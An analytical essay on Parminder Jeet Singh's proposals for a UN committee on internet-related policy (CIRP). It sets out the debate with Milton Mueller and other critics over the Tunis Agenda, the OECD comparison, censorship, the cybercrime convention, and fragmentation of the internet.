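# Parminder Jeet Singh's UN-centred plans for internet governance and the objections of Milton Mueller and other critics

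## Singh's proposals and the institutions they would change

Internet governance is the making of rules for the internet, including both the technical coordination that makes a web address lead to the same place everywhere and public policy on privacy, trade, security and speech online. The argument is over rules that reach across borders, since few people dispute that a government may legislate for its own territory. In multilateral governance, governments decide and others at most advise. Multistakeholder governance has companies, technical experts and civil society take part directly alongside governments.

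Parminder Jeet Singh has long argued that all governments should make these rules together at the United Nations. For years he was executive director of IT for Change, a non-governmental organisation in Bangalore that works on technology and social justice. He left that post "recently" and works as a researcher on platforms, data and AI, according to his World Economic Forum profile, *Parminder Jeet Singh*. He was also the first elected coordinator of the Civil Society Internet Governance Caucus, a worldwide network of activists and academics, according to re:publica's 2019 conference biography, *Parminder Jeet Singh*. He was a key organiser of the Just Net Coalition, which IT for Change and other groups founded in February 2014 to campaign for a more equal internet.

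Milton Mueller, an American professor of communications and information policy, has been one of Singh's most persistent opponents. He helped found the Internet Governance Project, a university research group that publishes analysis and commentary on who controls the internet.

### Who ran the internet around 2011

On the technical side, ICANN, a California non-profit corporation, coordinated the internet's domain names and addresses. It managed the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .in, under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which had to approve changes to the list. In 2009 the department and ICANN signed an Affirmation of Commitments, which declared ICANN independent of control by any one entity. In the United Nations' *Enhanced cooperation on public policy issues pertaining to the Internet* (2011), the Secretary-General reported that some governments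 and organisations had cited this as progress in a 2010 UN consultation. But the root zone contract stayed in force until 2016, and Singh (2012) wrote in *India's proposal will help take the web out of U.S. control*, an opinion piece for the newspaper The Hindu, that Washington was still free to end the relationship at any moment. ICANN was also subject to US law, which became a separate subject of dispute.

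Nothing comparable existed for general policy. UN agencies handled pieces of it, such as copyright or telecommunications. The UN's Internet Governance Forum (IGF) brought all stakeholders together once a year to talk but had no mandate to make policy. The OECD, then a group of 34 mostly rich countries, had an intergovernmental committee on digital policy that wrote principles and guidelines, with advice from stakeholder groups. On other matters, American companies in effect extended American law to the countries where they operated.

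### The Tunis Agenda and enhanced cooperation

Singh and his critics both argue from the Tunis Agenda, in which governments set out who should do what in internet governance at the end of the UN World Summit on the Information Society in 2005. India later attached the Agenda's main paragraphs to its own proposal, which Prakash (2011) published in full in *India's Statement Proposing UN Committee for Internet-Related Policy*.

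Paragraph 35 divides the roles but uses the word "authority" only for states. It calls policy authority over public policy issues on the internet "the sovereign right of States". The private sector has an important role in the technical and economic fields, and civil society has one "especially at community level". Intergovernmental organisations help to coordinate policy, and international organisations contribute to technical standards and related policies.

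The term "enhanced cooperation" comes from paragraph 69, in which governments recognised a need for such cooperation so that they could carry out their responsibilities in international internet policy "on an equal footing", though not in day-to-day technical matters with no bearing on policy. This meant equality among governments, and the US government had more than an equal share. Paragraph 70 extends the process to globally applicable principles for managing critical internet resources, chiefly names, addresses and the root zone. Under paragraph 71, the UN Secretary-General was to start the process by the first quarter of 2006.

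The Secretary-General conceded in his 2011 report that the summit had not specified the design of the enhanced cooperation process, its means or the results to expect. His office had asked ten organisations, including ICANN and the OECD, to report on what they were doing, and little else had happened. This left room for two readings. IT for Change's *Response to the questionnaire issued by CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* describes the purpose as a platform for governments, which would consult everyone else. *Our submission to the CSTD Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation*, from Internet Democracy Project, another Indian group, argues from the same paragraphs that enhanced cooperation cannot belong to governments alone, because paragraphs 69 to 71 all mention other stakeholders. The wording supports both readings, since it puts governments at the centre of the task but does not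 specify how closely the others must be involved.

Another interpretation was that enhanced cooperation was already happening, at the IGF and elsewhere. Singh strongly opposed this view. In May 2010 he told the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), which follows up on the summit, that enhanced cooperation and the IGF were "distinct complementary processes", the first for making policy and the second for discussing it. A version of the phrase entered that year's UN resolutions. According to *Where did the mysterious CIRP come from* (Singh 2012), the United States resisted the phrase's return in 2011 until almost midnight on the last day of negotiations.

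### India's text of 26 October 2011

India then proposed an institution. The speaker at the General Assembly was a member of the Indian parliament, as Dushyant Singh (2011), in *India's proposal for a United Nations Committee for Internet-Related Policies (CIRP)*, records; he is not the Singh of IT for Change. The committee was to have seven tasks:

1. develop and establish international public policies, and keep them coherent where issues cut across fields;
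2. coordinate and oversee the bodies that run the internet technically, global standard-setting included;
3. help states to negotiate treaties and other agreements on internet policy;
4. deal with questions of development;
5. promote and protect all human rights, economic and social ones and the right to development among them;
6. arbitrate and resolve disputes where necessary;
7. manage crises relating to the internet.

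CIRP would have fifty UN member states as members, with a fair spread across the regions. It would meet in Geneva for two working weeks a year, and more often if needed. The secretariat of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, would support it. CIRP would also have four advisory groups, one each for companies, civil society, engineers and academics, and international bodies, including those made up of governments. These four groups would organise themselves on agreed principles, meet back to back with the committee and give it recommendations. The IGF would also provide input.

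CIRP would report to the General Assembly every year and present recommendations for adoption and for circulation to other international bodies. A research wing would keep it up to date on a fast-changing subject. The regular UN budget would pay for the committee, and a separate fund, mainly for the research wing, would draw on domain name registration fees. Drawing on those fees would have given a UN body a claim on money from the system that ICANN coordinates.

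India described the plan as both multilateral and multistakeholder, and denied any intention to let governments "have the last word". But the design would have given it to them, since only states were members and the four groups could only "assist and advise". It is less clear how much power this would have given governments. The body's first task was to "establish" policies, but it would send its recommendations to the General Assembly, whose own resolutions on such matters do not bind states, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. India gave no procedure for arbitration or crisis management.

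The second task caused most of the controversy. Singh defended it in The Hindu by saying that India was content with the existing decentralised system and wanted only to move American oversight, "nothing more nothing less", to a body representing all countries. The clause is wider than that. Tamir Israel, who debated the matter with Singh on a civil society mailing list in 2016, pointed out that it covered every body responsible for the internet's technical functioning, including the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open group of engineers that writes the network's core standards. The Commerce Department's contract with ICANN gave the department no oversight of the IETF. Paragraph 69 is also hard to read as a mandate for supervising standard-setters, because it excludes day-to-day technical work.

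India said that none of this was new, and that CIRP reflected the common elements of four models that the UN Working Group on Internet Governance proposed in 2005. In his own history, Singh was more exact, writing that three of the four models included a new intergovernmental policy body and the fourth more or less kept the status quo. The feature common to all four was the IGF.

India presented the proposal as a draft. It asked for a working group under the CSTD to write detailed terms of reference, hoped to have the committee running within 18 months, and invited suggestions from all member states.

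### How the plan reached New York

IT for Change had asked for something similar ten months earlier, at a UN consultation in New York on 14 December 2010. According to its *Enhanced cooperation and global Internet governance*, the group proposed both a UN committee on internet policy and a working group on enhanced cooperation. The Secretary-General's report on the consultation confirms that some contributors suggested a permanent UN committee, possibly modelled on the OECD's, but does not name them.

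At the same meeting, before CIRP had a name, India, Brazil and South Africa, which coordinate as IBSA, called for a formal intergovernmental platform under the UN. *Report on 14 December consultation on enhanced cooperation* (Kabani, 2010) contains the account of the day that Bill Graham of the Internet Society, an organisation close to the internet's engineers, sent to his colleagues. Mueller, who was also there, objected from the floor that the IBSA plan would fragment cooperation instead of enhancing it.

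In September 2011 officials and activists from the three countries met in Rio de Janeiro, at a workshop that IT for Change had spent about a year helping to arrange. The workshop's background paper proposed a UN Committee for Internet Related Policies, mostly in text carried over from December. On the last day the officials met among themselves and drafted recommendations for a new UN body, which Singh says surprised the organisers. The draft called for this body to "integrate" the technical organisations as well as oversee them. Singh called the word an inadvertent mistake, and India dropped it. In October the three heads of government took note of the recommendations. About two weeks later India went to the General Assembly alone because, as Singh understood it, there was no time to agree a joint text.

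In 2012 Singh played down his part in CIRP. Indian newspaper articles had criticised the officials concerned, and he scoffed at the idea that a small NGO could have hoodwinked seasoned diplomats. He later claimed a larger part. In *OECD* (2016), the mailing-list exchange with Israel, he wrote that he had done "some background work" towards the proposal. In a message of January 2022, which Muthusamy (2022) quotes in *ICANN Accountability Mechanisms*, he said that India had picked its model from IT for Change's 2010 submission. The chain of documents makes this believable, but the account of what happened inside the Indian government rests on Singh's word, and he describes some of it as hearsay.

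Singh has consistently said that IT for Change wanted a committee for general policy only, and that India added the oversight of technical bodies. He said India did so because it had no time to work out a separate plan for ICANN and could hardly bring the UN a proposal under the Tunis Agenda that ignored paragraph 70. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because paragraph 70 is about developing principles, which doesn't require supervising anyone.

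Singh soon wanted the clause removed. On 22 May 2012, five days after his article in The Hindu, he spoke at the CSTD in Geneva. He conceded that 50 or 100 governments working through ordinary UN procedure might be the wrong overseers for the internet's core (Singh, 2012, *CSTD Session on Enhanced Cooperation on Public Policy Issues*). He suggested leaving CIRP to general policy and giving oversight to a separate, very light international body with a narrowly defined role. Its members might be chosen from technical and academic circles through some national selection process. He called this "just an idea". India later separated general policy from oversight as well.

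### The case for a table with every country at it

Without the oversight clause, Singh's argument is simpler and a good deal stronger. Its premise is that global internet rules already exist and that most of the world has no part in making them. In the Geneva speech he described three ways this happens. First, companies such as Google and Facebook settle policy questions themselves, and users everywhere live with the result. Second, the same companies build the law and policy preferences of their home country, mostly the United States, into their products. Third, the policies of smaller groups of states spread by default. The OECD had recently adopted principles for internet policy making and wanted non-members to accept them too, while the Council of Europe was working on guidelines for search engines and social networks.

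People often asked Singh whether any global policy questions were left for a UN body, and he pointed to the crowded calendars of the OECD and the Council of Europe. This is a good answer, because if rich countries have enough cross-border internet policy to fill a year of meetings, the only question left is who should do the work. Singh saw no reason why it should not be "all countries sitting together in the first place". In a speech four days before the one at the CSTD, in IT for Change's *CSTD meeting on enhanced cooperation on public policy issues*, he argued on democratic grounds that every country should take part on an equal footing, and that only the UN or something like it can offer that.

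In The Hindu, Singh listed the issues at stake, including the duties of search engines and social networks, data flows across borders, intellectual property, trade and tax, privacy, and cultural diversity. He did not think that leaving these issues alone was neutral. Northern governments had been passive about net neutrality, the principle that networks treat all traffic alike, and had not enforced competition law against the internet monopolies. In his view, both failures were eroding the open, bottom-up network that these governments praised. Just after India's speech, New (2011) reported in *Amid Global Effort To Fill Internet Policy Gaps* that the United States was also moving increasingly towards unilateral blocking of online activity that it held to breach its laws. In October 2012, Singh wrote that if the dominant powers could hold off change for a few more years, it would be too late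 to alter the network's basic architecture.

This reasoning depends heavily on treating "every country" as "everyone". A committee of fifty states leaves out 143 of the UN's 193 members at any given time, though rotation and the General Assembly's final say soften that. The larger difficulty is that a government's seat gives its people a voice only to the extent that the government answers to them. Singh knew this, and said it was his "firm belief" that making internet governance more democratic between countries would always help democracy within them. A reader who does not share that belief will find the case for equal states much less persuasive than a case for equal people.

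Singh also made the strategic argument that developing countries were unhappy with American control and would take their complaint somewhere. China and Russia were offering more authoritarian plans, and another option was the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, with what Singh called its "politics of technical control". CIRP gave these countries an alternative proposed by a democracy, with advisory seats for non-governmental groups. In Geneva he directed the argument at the engineers, saying that those who most valued the distributed system should be the first to settle the oversight question, because otherwise the discontented would look for a top-down replacement of the whole arrangement. This is a plausible reading of diplomatic incentives, but India's text would still have allowed China and Russia onto the committee, because it allocated seats only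 by regional balance, regardless of how governments treated speech at home.

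## Would a UN committee hand power to governments that censor?

Many of CIRP's critics were Indians arguing with their own government, and they did not all fear the same thing.

### What the Indian critics objected to

On 19 September 2012, eleven months after India took the proposal to the General Assembly, the Indian business federation FICCI held a panel on it. According to Index on Censorship's *India discusses proposals to regulate the internet* (2012), this was the first time that government, business and civil society had debated it together. Ambassador A. Gopinath defended the plan, but the other speakers almost drowned him out. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, an independent member of parliament, questioned the need for it, saying it "seems like a solution in search of a problem". Several speakers worried that authoritarian governments would use the fifty-member body to restrict free expression.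 Paranjoy Guha Thakurta, president of the Foundation for Media Professionals, said people were right to fear that governments want subtle control over what they read and watch.

People at the panel also laughed at the government's promise of "quick-footed and timely" decisions from a committee that would meet for two weeks a year. The Hindu's *India's proposal for government control of Internet to be discussed in Geneva* had made the same criticism that May. The criticism is fair, but it conflicts with the fear of a global censor, because a committee that can't keep up with the internet is not going to police it. The more realistic danger is that it would agree on loose principles that national censors could cite.

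The panel broadly agreed that the government had failed to consult industry and civil society before drafting the proposal. Index on Censorship's *India changes its internet governance position* repeated a newspaper's allegation that officials had consulted a single NGO, IT for Change. Singh replied in his history of CIRP that India, Brazil and South Africa had publicly called for a UN platform in 2010, and that civil society had hardly responded. He added that two Indian civil society groups attended the Rio workshop. These were IT for Change and the Centre for Internet and Society, a Bangalore research group, which sent Pranesh Prakash. However, attending the workshop did not amount to being consulted on the proposal.

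In *For an unfettered Internet* (2014), Subi Chaturvedi, an Indian free-expression advocate, made the most detailed case that a UN committee would empower governments that censor. She accepted that American influence over ICANN had to shrink, but said India's plan would take the internet "out of the frying pan into the fire" by replacing one country's influence with the control of many governments deciding behind closed doors. She argued that a UN body would produce treaties and states would change their laws to comply. Authoritarian governments would be equal members, so they could secure wide state powers to block and take down content. Indians can challenge a bad Indian law in court, but she argued they would have no remedy if a treaty allowed blocking on grounds of "cultural sensitivity" and officials interpreted it broadly. Even the advisory seats were uncertain, because member governments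 would write the body's rules once it was set up.

The part of her argument about courts is the weakest. A treaty binds India only if India joins it, and it generally becomes enforceable there only when parliament passes a law. Judges can test that law against the constitution, as they can any other. Her point about the advisory seats is harder to answer, because India was only proposing a draft and could not guarantee them.

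In *Is India reviving its proposal for a multilateral UN body*, written after India returned to the idea in 2013, Anja Kovacs of the Internet Democracy Project made the more general objection that it put governments in charge whatever the issue. She accepted that if a multistakeholder group concluded that privacy needed a new treaty, governments should take over, because negotiating treaties is their job. But under her model, all the stakeholders must broadly agree on a solution, and on how to pursue it, before it goes forward. India's plan required agreement only among governments, which could ignore everyone else's advice and were more likely to let geopolitics decide. She does not discuss how requiring broad agreement among all stakeholders lets the large internet companies hold up any rule aimed at them.

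Of the critics, Prakash came closest to Singh's position. Prakash (2012) wrote in the Times of India in June 2012 that a "CIRP-like mechanism might well be the preferred option", because states were already regulating the internet individually, with effects far outside their borders. The United States had seized the domain names of Spanish file-sharing sites that were legal in Spain, and India's rules for internet intermediaries required companies worldwide to comply. The IGF could not even recommend a policy. A single UN body might also stop less open UN agencies from making internet rules on their own.

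He found that India had listed the committee's tasks without limiting its powers in carrying them out, and that nothing obliged the governments to heed their advisers. He thought this unsatisfactory given what states such as Iran and China did online. He also borrowed Mueller's point that multistakeholder governance is only a process and contains no principle about when a government may block a website. CIRP had no such principle either, beyond its general task of protecting human rights.

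### Mueller's reading of CIRP

Mueller was calmer about the proposal than most of its critics. In 2011 he wrote an analysis for the Internet Governance Project describing exactly what India had proposed, because talk of a UN takeover was already spreading. He wrote that CIRP would put governments on top, reversing the arrangement at ICANN, where business and civil society groups develop policy and governments sit in an advisory committee. But he did not think it was a "lunge for direct regulatory power", because the committee would send recommendations to a General Assembly that would gain no new authority over the internet, and "recommendations are not laws". He compared CIRP to a government-centred IGF with the power to recommend.

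The clause on overseeing the technical bodies bothered Mueller. It appeared in the main text of India's speech but not in the annex describing the committee, and he wondered whether it was left over from the draft by India, Brazil and South Africa. The annex did, however, provide for income from domain registration fees. That could mean a new charge on users, a tax on ICANN or donations from it, or a plan to take ICANN over. Mueller called it "very unintelligent" to leave this open. If India did intend a takeover, he said, its proposal would be "dead on arrival", and India would have given its opponents all the arguments they needed.

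If India wanted only money, Mueller expected a two-track regime. ICANN, the engineers and the regional address registries would keep making the decisions that run the network, while governments discussed policy in parallel at the UN. ICANN might even help pay for the UN discussions, since it had surplus funds and a record of spending them on political cover. Mueller found this arrangement attractive because governments tired of American and European dominance might abandon ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, which he considered a "thinly veiled cover" for the special powers of the United States and its close allies.

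On this reading, CIRP would have had very little power to censor. Mueller was right about its formal powers, and he was also right to warn about the oversight clause, which drew most of the criticism. But he said almost nothing about another of CIRP's tasks, helping states negotiate treaties, and Chaturvedi's fear depended on treaties.

### Singh's replies

Two days after its critical report, The Hindu published an opinion piece by Singh answering what he called two misconceptions. He denied that India wanted to take over the technical system. He also rejected the claim that CIRP was not multistakeholder, arguing that its advisory groups and its link to the IGF made it "perhaps more multi-stakeholder" than any other global body dealing with substantive policy.

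Singh gave censorship much less space. He wrote that progressive groups must take up freedom of expression at the national level, without losing sight of the power that the United States and a few companies were accumulating globally. This is hard to reconcile with his objection to the OECD's principles, which was that principles written by a few governments spread to everybody else. By the same reasoning, content principles written by a committee that includes censoring governments would also spread, and free speech would no longer be a purely national matter.

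In a Geneva speech the next day, which IT for Change published, Singh was more direct about governments. He admitted "significant gaps" between people and the governments that claim to represent them, wider in some countries than in others. But he would not give up on democracy just because it was incomplete, and he asked whether his opponents wanted someone from Google or Microsoft to vote on policy alongside a government. That is a good question for anyone who wants equal roles for all stakeholders, but a weaker response to Prakash, who asked for limits on the committee's powers and some assurance that it would listen.

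In a speech on 22 May, Singh offered to take ICANN oversight out of CIRP. He complained that CIRP was mostly about general policy, while almost all the responses concerned the technical side. His complaint was reasonable. The offer dealt with Mueller's main worry but not Chaturvedi's, because rules about search engines, social networks and online media belong to general policy, which Singh wanted the committee to keep.

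Singh presented the fullest version of his plan in December 2016, in a paper submitted to the UN Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation (WGEC), which met in two rounds between 2013 and 2018. In *Response to the Questionnaire of CSTD's Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation*, Singh (2016) wrote that the oversight function "should be deleted". He argued that claiming a UN body on digital issues means UN control of the internet is as far-fetched as claiming that the World Health Organization controls national health policy. Such agencies do research, help countries build norms and, where all members agree, help develop treaties. He recommended the OECD digital committee as a model, partly because rich countries would find it awkward to oppose their own design.

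In the same paper, Singh no longer considered even a well-resourced committee enough. He wanted a full UN agency, and one of its early tasks would be to help negotiate a "Framework Convention on the Internet", similar to the climate convention.

### The comparison with the OECD

Singh had been comparing plans for a UN body to the OECD since before CIRP was proposed, and he came to treat the comparison as decisive. In the OECD's digital committee, governments decide after taking advice from groups for business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community. India proposed the same arrangement for the UN. The Internet Society and other defenders of multistakeholder governance praised the OECD's arrangement but denounced India's proposal, which Singh called hypocrisy. In February 2016 he asked civil society groups how they would respond to a UN body "exactly, repeat, exactly" like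 the OECD's, except that all countries, or a rotating group of them, would take part. He also asked why, if they objected to governments having the last word, they did not tell the OECD so.

Tamir Israel, a Canadian internet lawyer who had worked with the OECD committee, gave what Singh called the best argued answer he had received in years. Israel wrote that the committee produces reports and at most "soft law", which many member states never implement. Civil society can't veto a document, but it can refuse to endorse one, which weakens it because its only force is its legitimacy. Three of CIRP's tasks would have involved binding action: overseeing the technical bodies, facilitating treaties and arbitrating disputes. The OECD model was "nowhere near robust enough" for that kind of work.

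Singh replied that UN bodies rarely make hard law either, and that other OECD committees have helped produce treaties, for instance on bribery. India had since separated the oversight function from the rest. He also asked why ICANN counted as multistakeholder under American oversight, when the same oversight by all countries was "command and control". His best reply was to Israel's claim that the OECD had only once adopted a policy document over civil society's sustained objections. Singh pointed out that this document was the principles for internet policy making, the most important one the committee had produced.

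In his next message, Israel wrote that he could not think of any output of the OECD's digital committee that had become a treaty, whereas Singh's UN body would keep a treaty role. Singh had also brought up the Council of Europe, whose cybercrime convention is often described to developing countries as the gold standard. Israel agreed that the Council coordinates treaties, but he noted that it also has a parliamentary assembly, a court and a binding human rights instrument. He argued that the UN has nothing comparable to limit the harm that a purely state-led treaty body might do, so a UN body of that kind would need to give stakeholders a stronger role than the OECD does.

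This difference is real but smaller than it looks from outside Europe. A country in Asia or Africa that joins the Council's cybercrime convention does not come under the European Court of Human Rights, so its citizens are subject to the treaty's police powers without recourse to the court that Israel relied on.

Israel had the stronger argument about the text of CIRP. Singh could have met most of Israel's objections by giving up treaties and arbitration as well as oversight, but ten months later he asked for a framework convention. Israel gave little reason to oppose a UN committee that only wrote reports and recommendations, apart from remarking that the development arm of the International Telecommunication Union already did much the same work.

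Neither Singh nor Mueller spent much time on CIRP's membership. Singh presented it as the only difference between his proposal and the OECD, and seemed to treat that difference as minor, but for Chaturvedi and the speakers at the FICCI panel it was the main problem. The OECD comparison is a strong reply to critics who say CIRP gave stakeholders too small a role, but it hardly answers those who object to which governments would vote. OECD membership doesn't exclude governments that censor, however. Turkey, a founding member, blocked both Twitter and YouTube in 2014.

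In January 2022, six years after the exchange with Israel, Singh put the question to Wolfgang Kleinwächter on a mailing list for ICANN's individual users. Kleinwächter is an emeritus professor at the University of Aarhus and author of *Cybersecurity, Internet Governance, and the Multistakeholder Approach* (2021). He conceded that the advisory committees, copied from the OECD, were a good idea, and suggested one for the UN's intergovernmental talks on cybersecurity. But he disliked the idea of a centralised, "one size fits all" body for every internet issue, because managing addresses and strengthening international security need different arrangements. At the IGF in Nairobi he had asked an Indian official whether the new body would manage internet addresses, and got an unclear answer. He also granted that many Western governments, including Germany's, supported the multistakeholder approach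 only in words.

In a rejoinder quoted by Carlton Samuels (2022), another member of the list, in the thread *ICANN Accountability Mechanisms*, Singh answered the charge of "one size fits all" by listing what the OECD committee had worked on, from security and tax to children, consumer protection and blockchain. He argued that if this range was acceptable for the OECD, it could not be the objection to CIRP. He also said that he had cleared up the confusion over technical oversight in May 2012 and then repeatedly at meetings of the WGEC, where Kleinwächter was also a member and never responded. Singh assumed that Kleinwächter's question in Nairobi had been about CIRP, but the Nairobi meeting took place in September 2011, a month before India's speech. Kleinwächter must have been asking about the three-country draft, which still spoke of "integrating" the technical bodies, so his worry was reasonable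 at the time.

Singh's new example was artificial intelligence. He said the OECD had adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, "immediately pushed it on the G20", and now wanted the whole world to accept it through the Global Partnership on AI. A summary, *OECD's Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes the text as a non-binding set of five principles and five recommendations. The partnership's terms of reference, in the OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describe it as bringing together countries that share the recommendation's values. "Forcing", Singh's word in an earlier message, is therefore too strong, and India joined the partnership at its founding. Still, the example follows the sequence he described in 2012, in which a small group writes the principles and then invites others to sign up. It also weakens the defence that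 soft law is harmless. If these texts matter enough to promote around the world, other countries have a reasonable claim to help write them.

### Evidence from India and from the UN cybercrime convention

India's record shows how much a government can censor without help from the UN. When CIRP became controversial in 2012, The Hindu reported it in the context of an existing dispute over the government's 2011 rules for internet intermediaries. Section 66A of the Information Technology Act, which Chaturvedi called draconian, made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages online until the Supreme Court struck it down in 2015. In August 2019 the government cut off the internet in Kashmir and kept it off for months. This record supports Singh's view that people win or lose their freedom of speech mainly within their own countries. It also weakens his claim that a proposal from India was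 the democratic alternative to the Chinese and Russian ones, because nobody could safely predict how India would vote on a rule about blocking.

The UN cybercrime convention suggests what happens when all states negotiate digital rules together. Russia pushed for it despite opposition from many Western governments, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024. It needs forty ratifications to enter into force. Chaturvedi's fear came only partly true. Early Russian proposals included extremism offences, but negotiators left them out. Iran called for a vote on deleting a clause against using the treaty to suppress human rights, including free expression, and a large majority voted to keep it.

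But the convention also obliges states to help one another gather electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. In some countries that includes criticising the ruler. Human rights groups and technology companies opposed the final text for reasons like this. A state can refuse a request it believes is political, so much depends on which states do. Censoring governments can therefore use the treaty even though they did not get to write it. This is closer to Israel's worry about treaties not backed by a court than to the idea of a UN censor.

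### India's retreat and partial return

India's government had begun to soften its position before the WGEC existed. At the Geneva meeting of May 2012, its representative promised a "pragmatic and flexible" approach and asked for a working group that would not prejudge the outcome. By the FICCI panel in September, sources had told Index on Censorship that enthusiasm for CIRP had waned even at the highest levels. At the Conference on Cyberspace in Budapest on 4 and 5 October, the junior telecoms minister Sachin Pilot indicated that India was moving away from control of the internet by governments or intergovernmental bodies and towards more dialogue. He confirmed to Index on Censorship that the government had decided to "nuance" its position. The official explanation was that India had only been supporting ideas from the Rio workshop, which is hard to reconcile with its decision to go to the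 General Assembly alone.

A year later India revived the idea, asking the WGEC to recommend a "multilateral body for formulation of international Internet-related public policies", with everyone except governments "in advisory capacity". The proposal did not include power to oversee the technical bodies, so India had in effect adopted the separation that Singh proposed in 2012. The new body would still develop principles for managing names and addresses. Kovacs doubted that anyone could write such principles properly without a central role for the people who already did that work at ICANN.

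She was also struck that the government did not consult the advisory group of stakeholders it had set up in August 2013 for this sort of question, and that its communications minister, Kapil Sibal, was publicly praising multistakeholder policy making as late as 17 October. When the WGEC's 42 members discussed the submission in Geneva that November, by her account, one Indian civil society representative and one other government, Saudi Arabia's, supported it.

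## Can governments make global internet rules without dividing the network?

The first round of the WGEC ended in 2014 without agreed recommendations. The UN's ten-year review of the World Summit led to a second round, which met five times over two years and ended on 31 January 2018, again without agreement. A few weeks later, Mueller wrote for the Internet Governance Project that the group's failure showed how futile it is to rely on governments for global internet policy.

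### Who emptied enhanced cooperation of meaning

Mueller is surprisingly hard on his own side in his history of the failure. He wrote that "enhanced cooperation" was diplomatic code for questions that nobody could settle in 2005, such as how to reconcile equality among states with American control of the root zone. After the summit, the United States and its closest intelligence allies joined with ICANN, the Internet Society and other technical bodies to "trivialize the definition and obstruct implementation". They counted almost any pleasant meeting between a domain registry and an official as enhanced cooperation. Some governments and activists hoped that the IGF could at least draft the non-binding principles the Tunis Agenda called for, but the United States and its industry allies prevented that as well.

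Mueller granted that these tactics may look dishonest, but thought they made strategic sense. The governments he calls sovereigntist want states to hold final authority over internet policy. In his view, they were using the Tunis Agenda to gain power, so their opponents had no incentive to cooperate.

This confirms much of what Singh had been complaining about since 2010. It also makes the WGEC rather poor evidence for Mueller's thesis, because if one side spent a decade preventing an agreement, the lack of one hardly proves that governments were incapable of reaching it.

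Richard Hill, a former official of the International Telecommunication Union and Singh's ally in the Just Net Coalition, made a similar point in a comment under the article. He noted that the WGEC included companies, civil society and technical experts as well as governments, and that these non-governmental members also disagreed among themselves. The United States and its allies thought nothing was needed beyond restating principles such as transparency. The other camp wanted to discuss security, privacy and the market power of dominant platforms. A UN group's report normally records its members' different views, but Hill said the American camp refused to include anything without consensus, so the WGEC could not even agree on a report. Hill was a partisan in this dispute, but Mueller's own account of the previous decade makes Hill's version easy to believe.

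### Mueller's case against state authority

Mueller's larger argument, which does not depend on the WGEC, begins with the idea that a government gets its authority from its own people. Internet rules affect people in many countries, so the "public" in "public policy" is transnational, and a national government represents it badly. Mueller concluded that the people and organisations involved should make the decisions directly, instead of leaving them to governments alone.

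Singh could reply that although each government represents only part of this public, together they represent all of it. Mueller answers that they don't, because governments negotiate for national advantage and their interests often clash with those of other states and of their own people.

Mueller also argued that nobody can separate policy from technical operation. The Tunis Agenda tried to, giving policy to states and day-to-day technical work to others. For example, whether anyone can look up the owner of a domain name is both a database setting and a privacy rule, and whoever runs the database has to choose. This means the technical bodies are making public policy, which is what Singh objects to. Mueller acknowledged that they do in a keynote in The Hague, published as the Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024). He said that non-state actors had been making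 public policy for names and addresses while officially denying it. He and Singh read the Tunis Agenda in much the same way and agree that ICANN doesn't fit it, but Singh wants to change ICANN and Mueller wants to discard the Agenda's division of roles.

Finally, Mueller argued that governments have too little in common politically to be given this authority. Sovereigntist states wanted intergovernmental supervision of the internet, Washington wanted openness as it understood it, and he thought neither side would ever persuade the other. He cited a UN group of government experts that had just failed to agree on norms for cyber conflict. He therefore called hopes of democratic global governance through intergovernmental bodies "fantasies", and attributed them to "a few leftist civil society organizations". He named no organisation, though IT for Change fits the description.

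This inference is too strong. Earlier groups of UN experts had agreed on voluntary norms in 2013 and 2015, and a later one did so in 2021. The 2024 cybercrime convention shows that governments can even agree on a treaty. It also suggests a better argument for Mueller, that governments agree more easily on police powers than on protections for users.

### Fragmentation without a technical split

Mueller's *Will the Internet Fragment?* (2017) sets out his view of how states affect the network. People usually imagine fragmentation as a technical break that stops devices in one part of the internet from exchanging data with devices in another. Mueller thought network effects made a lasting break unlikely, according to Hill's (2017) review, *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*. A network is more useful the more people are on it, so a country that left would lose most of the internet's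 value, and a rival network would start with almost no users. Company firewalls and temporary outages already stop some devices from reaching others, often for good reasons.

The more realistic danger is that governments leave the cables connected but restrict data and online services along national borders. A government can block foreign sites, require companies to store data at home or ban another country's apps, as India did with TikTok in 2020. Mueller calls this alignment and thinks that talk of "fragmentation" hides it. Budnitsky (2017), in the International Journal of Communication, reports that Mueller considers the division of cyberspace into national jurisdictions the core question of internet governance. In Hill's paraphrase, Mueller thinks internet policy should follow national borders "as little as possible".

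It is less obvious why a UN committee would make alignment worse. Prakash argued for something like CIRP partly because one rule agreed by every government is the opposite of 193 different rules. In his 2024 keynote, Mueller said that 193 states asserting sovereignty over a shared digital space leads to fragmentation. That is plausible if they act separately, but if they act together, it follows only if they fail to agree or if they agree on a text that lets each do what it likes at home. The second possibility isn't far-fetched, since the cybercrime convention leaves a good deal to national law. Still, this objection to Singh's plan depends almost entirely on a prediction about how negotiations would go.

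In 2023 the heads of ICANN and two regional address registries accused the UN's technology envoy of trying to sideline the technical community. Mueller's own group, the Internet Governance Project, replied that the UN had no power to take over any important internet function, and that raising the alarm distracted people from the real danger, which came from sovereign states. It cited the digital sovereignty policies of Europe, India and China, American plans to block Chinese apps, and a possible British ban on end-to-end encryption.

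### Popular transnational sovereignty

As an alternative to state authority, Mueller proposes popular transnational sovereignty, in which authority over the internet rightfully comes from its users and operators across borders. The idea goes back at least to 2014, when he told the IGF's closing ceremony that the participants seemed to be building "some new kind of political community".

Mueller's main example, from his book *Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), is ICANN's independence from the US government since 2016. The Internet Governance Project presents this as a test of whether global governance must always rest on state sovereignty. Mueller thinks ICANN passed, but acknowledges that the case was unusual. In the keynote, which drew on the book, he said that domain names were a new resource over which only one government had authority. Everyone also had a reason to cooperate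 because they needed a single consistent set of names. Even so, independence came 16 years after the original target date, and ICANN was "a mess for its first 12 years".

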